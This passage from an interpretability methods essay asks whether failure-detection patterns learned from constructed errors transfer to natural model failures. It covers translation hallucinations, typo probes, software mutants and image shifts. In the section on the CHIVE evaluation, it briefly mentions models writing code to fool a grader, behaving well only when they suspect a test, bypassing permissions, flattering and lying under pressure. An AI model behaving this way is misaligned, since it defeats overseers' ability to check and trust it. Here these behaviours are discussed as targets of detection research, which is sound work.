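When the wrong pairs shared a few translations, the model translated a German sentence about an unpleasant situation as one about a football player's victory. This output resembles the stock sentence about friendly staff in the natural German-English collection, and the two may have a similar origin. The damage was hard to notice because all four models scored within 0.4 BLEU points (out of 100) of the clean model on ordinary test sentences.

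These experiments show that wrong training pairs can cause natural hallucinations, but not that they cause most of them in ordinary systems. About 12% of the training data was wrong, and three of the four models saw the same few sentences a thousand times each. The effects were weaker from English to German, where the same treatments gave 3, 2 and 10 hallucinations instead of 7, 9 and 16. The researchers did not report inserting words into the damaged models' inputs, which would have shown whether wrong pairs also make provoked hallucinations more common.

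If different origins explain a failed transfer, the pattern should be strong on seeds from the training data and weaker on held-out seeds. The text of some natural hallucinations should also appear among the training translations. A researcher with access to the training data can search for that text, then test the pattern separately on hallucinations copied from the training data and on the rest. A researcher without access can still construct failures from text newer than the model.

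### The pattern records the edit

An edit changes what happens inside a model even when the output stays correct. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, show this with typing errors in Korean, where several letters combine into one syllable block and a wrong keystroke can alter the block or break it apart. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without typos and recorded the last token's hidden state. From the averages μ they calculated two directions:

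d_wrong = μ(clean, wrong answer) − μ(clean, right answer)

d_typo = μ(typo) − μ(clean, right answer)

Typos displaced inputs along a direction of their own. If they simply pushed the model into the state it is in when it gets an ordinary question wrong, that direction would coincide with the one for ordinary errors. Lee and Lee used the typo direction to draw their plot, so some displacement was guaranteed. The informative result is that inputs with typos shifted in the same way whether the model answered them correctly or not.

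They then trained a probe to recognise typos on three types of typo and tested it on a fourth type, with different questions. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.905 to 0.943 across the four models. A researcher who compared only correct answers to clean questions with wrong answers to misspelled ones could have mistaken the typo signal for a sign of failure. Testing it on a new type of typo would not have exposed the mistake, because the signal carries over well to new types.

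Their accuracy figures show how misleading this could be. One model, EXAONE-3.5-7.8B, answered 47.2% of the clean questions correctly and 41.4% of those with transposed letters. Suppose a researcher pools equal numbers of both and uses a perfect typo detector to find wrong answers. It would flag 53% of the wrong answers and 47% of the right ones, for an AUROC of 0.53. On counterfactual pairs, where every success is clean and every failure has a typo, its AUROC would be 1.

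Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, looked at which layers an edit affects. They added typos, simulated scanning errors, words replaced by others that sound the same, and three other kinds of noise to maths problems and other test questions. They measured how far each layer L shifted by comparing its average hidden states for the clean and edited versions:

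shift(L) = 1 − cos(h̄_clean, h̄_edited)

They also used activation patching, restoring the clean hidden states at one layer to see whether the right answer came back. In Phi-3.5 and Llama-3-8B, the layers that shifted most were mostly those where restoring the clean state helped least, and the rank correlation between the two measures across layers was between −0.72 and −0.88.

This makes sense in Llama-3-8B, where the shift builds up from layer to layer and patching works best in the first eight layers, before the damage has spread. The large shift in later layers is then mainly a consequence of changes in earlier ones. The result for Phi-3.5 is harder to explain, because Labiosa and colleagues describe its shift as large in the early layers, where patching also worked best. The two descriptions are consistent only if the shift falls sharply after the first layers and then rises again.

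The correlations are also weaker evidence than they appear. Neighbouring layers behave so similarly that each correlation is based on the equivalent of about three to five independent points. In three other models, restoring the clean states at every layer at once recovered at most 67% of the right answers, so Labiosa and colleagues treated the patching results for those models as exploratory. One of them, Gemma-2-9B, had a positive correlation of 0.39.

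A larger shift did not mean more failures. On three types of typo, the final-layer shift was larger in Llama-3-8B (0.066 to 0.105) than in Phi-3.5 (0.016 to 0.023), but Llama-3-8B kept 87–90% of its correct answers while Phi-3.5 kept 60–72%. Within Phi-3.5, the shift hardly differed between failures and successes in the first 15 layers. In the last few layers, the difference reached 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations for most types of noise, which corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.61 to 0.66.

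Some of a model's response to a typo may help correct it. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) found neurons that respond to typos, in early layers of Gemma 2 and late layers of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, and interpreted them as repairing the damaged words. If that is right, these neurons could be strongly active when the model succeeds.

Labiosa and colleagues also trained small add-on networks, called adapters, to help models cope with edited problems. In Qwen2.5-7B, adapters in layers 8 to 11 lowered accuracy on these problems by 7.8 percentage points, while adapters in the last four layers raised it by 0.3. They attribute the drop to changes in an early layer disturbing every later layer, even on clean inputs. However, adapters did not always do the most harm in the layers where patching had worked best. In Phi-3.5, adapters in the first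 ten layers lowered accuracy by about one point, compared with 5.3 points for those in the next five.

If a pattern reflects the edit, it should get stronger as the researcher adds more typos, even on inputs the model still handles correctly, and it should be absent from natural failures on clean text. The perturbed control tests the first prediction directly, and applying one, two and four typos to the same sentences makes that test more sensitive.

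### Strict thresholds keep only extreme failures

Comparing only disastrous translations with very good ones, as Xu and colleagues did, can make a weak relationship look strong. Suppose staticity and error severity are both normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.3. If a researcher divides all translations at the median severity, staticity separates the halves with an AUROC of about 0.64. Comparing the worst 1% with the best 20% raises the AUROC to about 0.82, with the same model and measure.

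Most natural failures are milder than constructed ones, so the AUROC will fall on them, and a researcher could easily blame the drop on their natural origin. If a severity threshold is the cause, the pattern should still work on the worst natural failures. Dale and colleagues' results for source contribution fit this explanation, with an AUROC of 0.987 for fully detached hallucinations and 0.849 for all hallucinations together.

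A researcher can check whether severity explains the loss by relaxing the threshold on the constructed failures in steps, for instance looking separately at BLEU scores below 0.03, from 0.03 to 0.10, and from 0.10 to 0.30. If the pattern already fades as these failures get milder, severity explains at least part of the loss. People need to label the translations in the milder bands, because many with a BLEU of 0.2 are correct paraphrases.

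Failures chosen because one model made them may also be specific to that model. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that a network called ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs did little better than chance on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate models, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ordinary photographs came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. The photographs were hard for ResNet-50 and weaker models, but not especially hard in general. A researcher can test for this by running the same edited inputs through a second model and counting how many still fail.

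### Natural failures are a mixture

A pattern may fit one kind of natural failure very well and the others not at all. If a researcher compares every kind with the same successes, the overall AUROC is a weighted average:

AUROC = Σₖ wₖ × AUROCₖ

Here wₖ is the share of failures that belong to kind k. Suppose 30% of natural failures are detached hallucinations, which the pattern detects with an AUROC of 0.95, and it does no better than guessing on the rest. The overall AUROC is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.50 ≈ 0.64, which is poor even though the pattern is excellent at detecting detached hallucinations. Opposite effects can also cancel out. For example, two equally common kinds of failure with AUROCs of 0.9 and 0.1 average 0.5.

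The formula also works in reverse. In the collection Dale and colleagues used, 118 of the 294 hallucinations were fully detached. If they measured both AUROCs against the same successes, source contribution must have had an AUROC of about 0.76 on the other 176 hallucinations.

In the experiments with wrong training pairs, each of the four types led to its own kind of hallucination. A corpus collected from the web could easily contain several of these types, which may be how such mixtures arise. Loops probably have high staticity, and copied sentences probably have a low source contribution.

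The mixture also depends on how developers trained the model. In knowledge distillation, a common practice, a new model learns from an older model's translations. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* used an automatic method to count likely hallucinations in such data. It found 41 in the original corpus, 120 in the clean model's translations of that corpus, and 688 in the translations by the model trained on shared wrong translations. These are not totals, because the method mostly caught reused sentences and missed many loops. Still, natural failures from a model trained on the last set would probably include far more reused sentences than those from a model trained on the original corpus.

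If the pattern fails to transfer because natural failures are a mixture of kinds, their scores should form two or more groups, one of which overlaps with the successes. Lowering the cut-off would then catch few more failures until it also flagged many successes. The best check is to have annotators label each failure by kind without seeing the attributions, and to report the pattern's recall and the number of cases for each kind.

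### The pattern stands in for something simpler

Sometimes a pattern separates failures from successes in both datasets, but only because it tracks something the researcher could have measured without attributions. Likely candidates are output length, repeated phrases, low confidence and task type (as in the retrieval data with its JSON prompts).

Labiosa and colleagues at first mistook an effect of output length for a gain in accuracy. They trained adapters with an added term to keep the model's hidden states stable, and Phi-3.5's accuracy on edited maths problems seemed to rise by 7.3 percentage points. But they had limited answers to 100 tokens and scored cut-off reasoning as an empty answer, which favoured any change that made the model write less. With a limit of 512 tokens, the same adapter lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. They recommend comparing such changes with a control whose answers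 have the same length.

Labels in an attribution study could have the same flaw. If the researcher counts every answer that reaches the length limit as a failure, any attribution score that rises with length will appear to detect failures. This will happen for both constructed and natural failures, because the labelling rule affects both in the same way.

A baseline that uses length alone shows how far length can explain the result. To see whether the attributions add anything, the researcher also has to compare outputs of similar length. In this invented example, a rule flags 20% of short outputs and 80% of long ones, regardless of whether they are correct:

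| Outputs | Failures | Successes | Failures flagged | Successes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 20 | 180 | 20% | 20% |
| Long | 100 | 100 | 80% | 80% |
| All | 120 | 280 | 70% | 41% |

The rule looks useful in the bottom row only because long outputs fail more often. Within each length group, it contains no information about failure.

Matching can also remove a real signal. If a model fails by getting stuck in a loop, comparing only outputs with equal amounts of repetition excludes much of the failure, so a researcher should report results with and without matching. On natural text, Xu and colleagues' detector did better than predicting from repeated phrases alone or from the model's probability alone, but they did not report results within matched groups. Scoring only the natural hallucinations without repeated phrases would be a simple way to add this.

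Lee and Lee used a similar control when they applied their probe. If the probe detected a likely typo, they had the model reason step by step before answering. Such reasoning helps on most questions, so accuracy could rise even if the probe chose questions at random. They therefore compared the probe with a random selection of the same number of questions. Depending on the model, the probe's advantage was between −0.09 and 0.27 percentage points at the lowest rate of typos and between 0.77 and 2.28 at the highest. For a failure detector, the equivalent control would be to flag the same number of outputs by length alone and compare the precision.

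### Artificial and real faults in software

Software engineers have a similar problem, because real bugs are hard to collect in large numbers. They often use *mutants*, which are copies of a program with one small artificial fault, such as a plus sign changed to a minus.

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?*, asked whether tests that catch more mutants also catch more real faults. They studied 357 real faults from five open-source programs totaling 321,000 lines of code. They found a statistically significant correlation that did not depend on code coverage, the share of a program that the tests run. They had to rule out coverage as the explanation because tests that run more of a program should catch more faults of both kinds.

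Later results are less favourable. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) cites a large study in which the correlation was weak once the researchers controlled for the number of tests. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026) also found weak correlations for individual sets of tests written by language models. But when results were combined for each model, the correlation between the share of mutants caught and the share of real bugs caught was between 0.53 and 0.70 for sets of three or five tests. The share of mutants caught was therefore a fairly good measure of which models write better tests, but a poor measure of how good a particular set is. Attribution patterns can likewise hold on average but fail in individual cases.

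Pearson, Campos and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating and improving fault localization*, tested whether methods for locating faults rank the same on artificial faults as on real ones. Each method lists a program's statements from most to least suspicious. Its EXAM score is the faulty statement's position in that list divided by the number of statements, so a score of 0.04 in a program of 1,000 statements means the faulty statement is 40th. The researchers compared seven methods on 310 real faults and 2,995 artificial ones, which they created in the statements that programmers had changed to fix the real faults.

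| Method | Mean score, artificial faults | Rank | Mean score, real faults | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metallaxis | 0.0432 | 1 | 0.0753 | 6 |
| Op2 | 0.0503 | 2 | 0.0476 | 5 |
| DStar | 0.0510 | 3 | 0.0404 | 1 |
| Ochiai | 0.0514 | 4 | 0.0405 | 2 |
| Barinel | 0.0562 | 5 | 0.0416 | 3 |
| Tarantula | 0.0569 | 6 | 0.0429 | 4 |
| MUSE | 0.0781 | 7 | 0.2061 | 7 |

The rank correlation between the two orders is only about 0.11. Pearson and colleagues also checked ten comparisons from earlier studies. Seven held on artificial faults, but none held on real ones. On real faults, four were reversed and six were not statistically significant. The smaller number of real faults does not explain this, because the differences on artificial faults stayed significant when the researchers averaged them down to 310 data points.

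The two rankings agree more than the correlation suggests. The five methods other than Metallaxis and Op2 are in the same order in both columns, though the differences between the best four on real faults are negligible. The ranking also depends on the choice of measure. Metallaxis did better than Ochiai on 168 real faults and worse on 124, but a few very bad results worsened its average.

The way Metallaxis works is a good explanation for its drop. It mutates each statement and checks how the test results change. If the fault is a mutant that turned a + b into a − b, another mutation can turn it back, so the fault is easy to find. But a single mutation could reverse almost none of the real faults. About 10% of the real faults also involved statements that the tool could not mutate, and it ranked those statements at the bottom of its list.

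Attribution studies could have the same problem. If a failure is constructed by inserting a random word at the start of a sentence, an attribution method that scores each word by deleting it would find the inserted word immediately, because deleting it restores the original sentence. A researcher who used such failures to choose an attribution method would probably favour this one, although few natural failures are caused by a single removable word. It would be safer to compare methods on several kinds of edit, including some that no single deletion can undo.

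### Synthetic and natural changes in images

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 image classifiers, all from 2020 or earlier, under 213 conditions. The synthetic conditions included added noise, blur, simulated fog and tiny changes designed to mislead the model. The natural ones used unmodified images from new sources. Because more accurate models tend to do better everywhere, the researchers measured how far each model exceeded what its ordinary accuracy predicted:

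ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy under the new condition, and β(acc₁) is the usual accuracy under the new condition for models with the same acc₁. If models that score 80% on the standard test usually score 70% on new photographs, a model that scores 80% on the standard test and 73% on the new photographs has ρ = 3 percentage points. Researchers could apply a similar correction to attributions by first predicting failure from length and confidence, then measuring how much the pattern improves the prediction.

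The synthetic conditions hardly predicted this extra robustness on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected in the same way as the standard test. Among models designed to be more robust or trained on extra data, the correlation was 0.24 for noise, blur and similar damage (about 6% of the variation) and −0.05 for the misleading changes. Some individual conditions, such as changes in brightness, predicted natural results better, but training on images with altered brightness did not make models much more robust on new data sets.

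Transfer was better where the natural changes resembled the synthetic ones. Models trained to resist tiny misleading changes were 6.7 and 4.9 percentage points more accurate than expected on two tests of nearly identical video frames. They were still, on average, 8.5 and 0.7 points less accurate on these frames than comparable models without the training. Taori and colleagues also cite Belinkov and Bisk, who found little transfer between synthetic and natural word substitutions in text.

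These comparisons do not apply directly to attributions. Pearson and colleagues ranked methods and Taori and colleagues ranked models, while a transfer test usually checks whether one pattern holds within one model. It could hold there even if the correlation across many classifiers is weak. A mutant is also a fault in the program, whereas a misspelling changes only the input to an unchanged model. The wrong training pairs in the translation experiments are closer to mutants, because they altered the model.

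In software, a programmer's fix shows where a real bug was, so Pearson and colleagues could check each method's list against it. Nobody has an equivalent record of which tokens or layers caused a natural model failure. Researchers can count how many natural failures a pattern detects, but they cannot check in the same way whether the attributions identify the right tokens or layers.

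## What a successful test shows about an explanation

Suppose a staticity rule derived from misspelled sentences also finds natural hallucinations, and does so better than simple measures such as length and repetition. The researcher can then predict some natural failures. The test doesn't show that staying fixed on the same source tokens causes the hallucinations, because the researcher changed the spelling and never changed staticity directly.

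Two different processes could produce a translation with a staticity close to 1. In one, the attention mechanism stays on the first few source tokens, so the decoder receives too little of the sentence and fills in the rest. In the other, the decoder has started a stock sentence, such as the one about friendly staff, and completes it from memory. The source may still receive some relevance, but the distribution of that relevance hardly changes because the choice of words no longer depends on the source. Forcing the attention to move might repair the first translation but would not repair the second, because there the staticity is a consequence of the failure.

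The order of events gives some evidence about which process is at work. Xu and colleagues calculated staticity over output that included words the model wrote after going wrong. In a collection where annotators have marked unfaithful words, a researcher could instead use only the steps before the first such word. If staticity rises only after that word, it can't have caused the error. If it is already high, it might have caused the error, though an earlier process could have caused both. This test can't be used on the many detached hallucinations that are wrong from the first word, because they have no earlier steps to measure.

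A large attribution also doesn't mean that changing that part of the model would have a large effect. *reward-lens* (2026) compares attributions with the effects of disruption in reward models, which score the answers of other models. For one pair of answers, the feed-forward part of the last layer had the highest attribution (5.60 units of reward), but disrupting it had almost no effect. The feed-forward part of the first layer had an unremarkable attribution and by far the largest effect (30.31). According to the paper, this is because parallel paths can replace what a late component supplies, but nothing later can recover what the first layers supply. The comparison used only one pair of answers for each quality, such as helpfulness, so it shows that a mismatch can occur but not how common it is.

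### Repairing natural failures

The most direct test is to change what the attribution identifies in a natural failure and see whether the failure goes away. *CausalFlow* (2026) makes repair its definition of a cause. It covers agents, which are models that work through a task in several steps. The method replaces one step of a failed run, keeps the earlier steps and runs the later ones again:

CRS(sᵢ) = 1 if at least one of K replacements for step sᵢ leads to success, and 0 otherwise.

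This definition is easy to apply but lenient. If an irrelevant replacement has a 10% chance of success, five attempts have a 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41% chance of at least one success. A replacement can also add new information. If the last step states the answer, writing the correct answer there will always repair the run, even if the mistake happened ten steps earlier. A successful repair shows that changing that step was enough to avoid the failure, but the failure may have begun elsewhere.

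A researcher therefore needs a control that changes other parts by the same amount. One measure of the amount is the length of the difference between the new and old hidden states, |h′ − h|. The control should use the same layer and the same number of attempts, because a small change in an early layer can have more effect than a large one in a late layer. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

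| Change to the hidden states | Natural failures repaired | Correct outputs spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Parts with the highest attribution | 60 of 200 | 10 of 200 |
| Other parts of the same layer, by the same amount | 24 of 200 | 12 of 200 |

Here, any change of this size repairs about 12% of the failures, so the attribution accounts for a gain of 18 percentage points, not 30. If the control had also repaired 60 failures, the attribution would have been no better than picking parts at random. The control is especially important for near misses, where almost any disturbance can switch the model from one token to the other. The masking test on benchmark failures and the repairs of reasoning steps and retrieval answers all lacked this control.

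The tools used to make the change can also affect the model's output. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tests attributions to the features of a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a small number of active features and then converts them back. This conversion loses some information, so the output can change even if nobody edits a feature. The paper therefore compares every edited run with one that includes the conversion but no edits. It treats the attribution scores as correlational and relies on the edits for evidence about causes.

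A failed repair doesn't rule out the explanation, because other parts of the model can compensate. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes how later components adjust when a researcher removes an earlier one, so that the behaviour partly survives. Suppose component A adds 3 to a wrong token's logit, which causes a later component B to subtract 2. Together they add 1. If the researcher removes A, B no longer subtracts 2, so the logit falls by only 1. If the wrong token was ahead by 2, removing A won't repair the failure, even though the attribution of 3 to A was correct. If the researcher held B at its original value while removing A, the logit would fall by the full 3.

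Successful repairs can mislead too. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) cites earlier work in which patching part of a hidden state changed a model's behaviour through a direction that the unaltered model does not use. Such a patch can control the output without revealing the mechanism that normally produces it. Researchers can check for this by testing whether natural failures and successes differ along that direction before any patching. If they don't, the repair has probably bypassed the original cause.

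A successful repair may also cover only part of the mechanism. When a researcher patches a few attention heads, the rest of the model keeps running. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) points out that recovery under these conditions does not prove that the patched heads are sufficient by themselves.

### Predicting the effect of new edits

An explanation should also help someone predict what the model will do on untried inputs. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen et al., 2025) describes this criterion as how well an explanation lets users infer the model's output on related counterfactuals. Meeting it is harder than detecting failures, because a detector only has to recognise a failure that has already happened.

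Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program and Anthropic, used this criterion in *Would this change your answer?* to evaluate interpretability tools on natural behaviour. Their method, CHIVE, starts with ordinary transcripts. For the main evaluation, they took 4,714 prompts, mostly from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and sampled 30 responses to each.

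The language model Claude Opus 4.6 then looked for unexpected behaviours that occurred in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt. For each one, it wrote a fixed yes-or-no question to identify the behaviour in a single response. An agent ran 5 to 15 experiments to find the cause. In each experiment, the agent edited the prompt and sampled 30 new responses, and a separate model answered the fixed question for each response. A final judge scored how well the experiments supported the agent's explanation.

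In one example, the function randomNum(max, min) multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by "max", rounds down and adds "min". With the inputs 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. When asked to explain a script containing the function, Gemma-3-27B, an open model, gave the range as 2 to 9. It misdescribed the range in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30.

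In the other edits, the names "upper" and "lower" still led to errors in about 57% of responses. Showing the function without the surrounding script left the error rate about the same, at 93%, and even with a comment explaining what the parameters do, the rate was 73%. These results support the explanation that the names misled the model. High attribution scores for "max" and "min" would have been much weaker evidence, because a model that described the range correctly would also have to use those parameters.

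Karvonen and colleagues used only the measured outcomes as correct answers, because many of the written explanations were probably incomplete or partly wrong. Each test item was a claim that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled the claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The gap between these thresholds makes the labels fairly reliable, since the difference between two samples of 30 has a standard error of about 13 points when the behaviour occurs half the time. But it also excludes edits with moderate effects, so the test is probably easier than predicting the outcome of an arbitrary edit.

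### Three tools that did not help

The evaluation set for Gemma contained 1,294 claims. An agent read the transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In the other conditions, it could also make up to five calls to one of three tools:

- An *activation oracle* is a model that answers questions about another model's hidden states.
- A *natural-language autoencoder* describes a hidden state in ordinary text.
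- A sparse autoencoder lists the most active features, with a short description of each.

The table gives the AUROC for three different models in the role of the agent.

| Information available to the agent | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
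| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on reading the transcript, and two of them made Gemini clearly worse. With Opus 4.8, the difference stayed between −0.012 and +0.004 when the number of calls or token positions changed, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. The tools also didn't help on a second target model, Qwen3-8B, or when Karvonen and colleagues removed their quality filters, which increased the Gemma set to 4,433 claims.

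These tools describe hidden states and are not attribution methods, so the result is not direct evidence against LRP or attribution graphs.

Information about a model can fail to explain its behaviour. The tools' output almost always mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but the agent could usually see both in the transcript already. It needed to know how they were related. A judge examined the natural-language autoencoder's output for 479 true claims and found an explicit statement that the feature caused the behaviour in only 3. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the prediction from the transcript raised the AUROC by only 0.001.

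The agent did take the tools into account. The natural-language autoencoder changed the agent's yes-or-no answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, mostly to a prediction of no effect. Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the changes roughly cancelled out.

In one case, a user asked about goals on the streaming site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma filled in "xqc", a default value it had copied from the description of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one. This misled the agent into lowering its probability that changing the default would matter from 0.56 to 0.32. The descriptions may have been accurate about what the hidden states contained, but they suggested the wrong cause.

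Attribution methods might do better on this test, because their scores at least connect particular inputs to an output. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that finding the relationship may require access to the model's weights or circuits, and LRP uses the weights. They excluded tools that alter the model or prompt, because such tools could come close to running the experiment being predicted, but calculating LRP scores alters neither. A researcher could give the agent those scores for the same claims and compare it with an agent that reads only the transcript.

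### Whether the result applies to practical uses

In a blog post accompanying the paper, Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons why the tools could still be useful in practice. Anyone who can sample from the model could run these experiments, but Anthropic mostly uses such tools on questions that nobody can check that way. Most of the behaviours were also simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. More sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer internal representations.

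In practice, investigators also tend to ask what a model believed, for example whether it regarded bypassing a permission as legitimate. Detecting such a belief can be valuable even if it doesn't predict the effect of an edit. Investigators can also focus on unusually specific or surprising tool output, which may be more informative than the average output in this test.

One of the authors adds another reason in a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the forum version of the post. The test favours methods that look only at inputs and outputs, because every cause in it is something a prompt edit can change. He expects interpretability to help most where such edits are hard to make, such as when a model behaves well because it suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. Checking that with prompts would require a convincing scenario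 in which the model could do serious harm.

These are good reasons not to generalise the result to every use, but they aren't evidence that the tools work in those other settings. A claim about belief often also implies a counterfactual. Saying a model thought the bypass was legitimate is reassuring only if it would have refused had it thought otherwise. Karvonen and colleagues accept this point and recommend treating causal claims from the tools as suggestive. They also note that most case studies in Anthropic's reports on new models lack a comparison with simply reading the transcript. Attribution studies could include the same comparison by asking someone to predict the effect of an edit with and without the scores.

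A follow-up, *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), found a similar result on a different task. It tested how well several methods detected behaviours such as flattery, lying under pressure and cheating on coding tasks. An activation oracle had an average AUROC of 0.796, and an outside model that only read the transcripts reached 0.828. A version of the target model trained to answer questions about its own behaviour reached 0.907. That is good detection, but it doesn't show that the model's answers identify the causes of its behaviour.

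### From natural behaviour to planted hints

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE to train models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims from ordinary prompts and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. They then tested whether each model could predict if removing a planted hint from a prompt would change its answer. The hints included a user's opinion on who was in the wrong in a personal dispute and a claim that a Stanford professor favours answer B.

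The table shows accuracy on these questions, calculated from the published rates of correct and false "yes" answers. Guessing gives 50%. The last column shows the accuracy of Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts.

| Target model | Type of hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | User's opinion | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B | Hint in a knowledge test | 50% | 65% | 83% |
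| Qwen3.5-397B | User's opinion | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Hint in a knowledge test | 59% | 72% | 80% |

This is transfer from natural cases to artificial ones, whereas a study of constructed failures needs the reverse. Accuracy improved in all four tests, but by very different amounts. The larger model rarely answered "yes" even after training, so it was less accurate than its ranking of the cases would allow. As with the failure detectors, a model can still rank cases well when its cut-off doesn't carry over.

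The behaviours in the training data arose naturally, but the labels came from artificially edited prompts. In both training and testing, the models predicted whether an edit would change an answer, and this similarity may have helped the transfer. The result also concerns models' predictions about themselves, so it doesn't show that an attribution pattern would transfer in the same direction.

Training the models to write explanations worked less well. Karvonen and colleagues gave these explanations to other models that had to predict the effects of edits. This helped weaker models but made stronger ones less accurate, because the explanations often contained confident, specific claims that were wrong. Training can therefore make an explanation sound better but less useful for prediction.

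### Attribution tests with a known answer

In all these tests, researchers judge an explanation by its consequences, because nobody knows the true attribution for an ordinary trained model. An older approach is to build a model whose true attribution the researcher knows. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) designed a dataset and a neural network and set the network's weights by hand.

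The network's task was to find the most common foreground colour in an image by counting pixels. It recognised a colour from its red, green and blue values:

C(r, g, b) = max(0, I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) − 2)

Each I is 1 if the value matches the target colour and 0 if it doesn't. A pixel that matches on all three values gives 3 − 2 = 1, while one that matches on two gives 0. The network then adds up these results for each colour, so every foreground pixel matters equally and the background doesn't matter at all. Zhang and colleagues therefore knew what a correct attribution should look like.

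Designing the data alone would not have shown which features the network used. In another experiment, the researchers trained a network on images with relevant objects in the centre and at the edge. It reached 100% accuracy but used only the objects at the edge. If the researchers had assumed that it used both, an attribution method that correctly ignored the centre would have looked wrong.

They compared each attribution with the known answer using a version of F1 for continuous scores. If aⱼ is the attribution of pixel j, and gⱼ is 1 for relevant pixels and 0 for the rest, then

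precision = Σⱼ |aⱼgⱼ| / Σⱼ |aⱼ|

recall = Σⱼ |aⱼgⱼ| / Σⱼ |gⱼ|

Suppose an image has four pixels with scores of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the first two are relevant. The relevant pixels receive 1.5 of the 2 units of attribution, so precision is 0.75. Recall is also 1.5/2 = 0.75, so F1 is 0.75. A method failed if its F1 was below 0.5.

Integrated gradients passed when the baseline was the true background colour but failed when the baseline was black, a common default only slightly different from the background. DeepSHAP found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. That would be a serious problem in contrastive attribution, which depends on the sign.

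The test can only count against a method. A single model on which a method fails is enough to show that the method is not faithful for every model of that type, but passing on one model doesn't show that it will pass on the others. A hand-built colour counter is also much simpler than a trained translation model. Zhang and colleagues studied only image tasks and did not include Transformers.

They also used the network to check a common way of evaluating attributions, which is to change the highest-scoring pixels and see how much the output changes. They made one version of the network respond unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as trained models can on inputs unlike their training data. They then ranked the attribution methods by three such evaluations and compared each ranking with the one based on the known answer. The table shows the rank correlations.

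| Evaluation | Normal network | Unpredictable on unfamiliar colours |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Agreement was lower in all three cases when the network responded unpredictably, and it almost disappeared for insertion. The same thing could happen in a repair test on a language model. If masking a word or altering a hidden state produces something that did not occur in training, the output may change because the input is strange, even if the word or state didn't matter.

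A researcher could build a similar test for staticity, using a small Transformer with hand-set weights that translates an artificial language word by word, so that the researcher would know the correct source token for each output word. One version of the model could fail by staying on the first source token, and another by switching to a stored sentence. If LRP gave high staticity for both, the researcher could not use the pattern to tell the two mechanisms apart even in this simple case.
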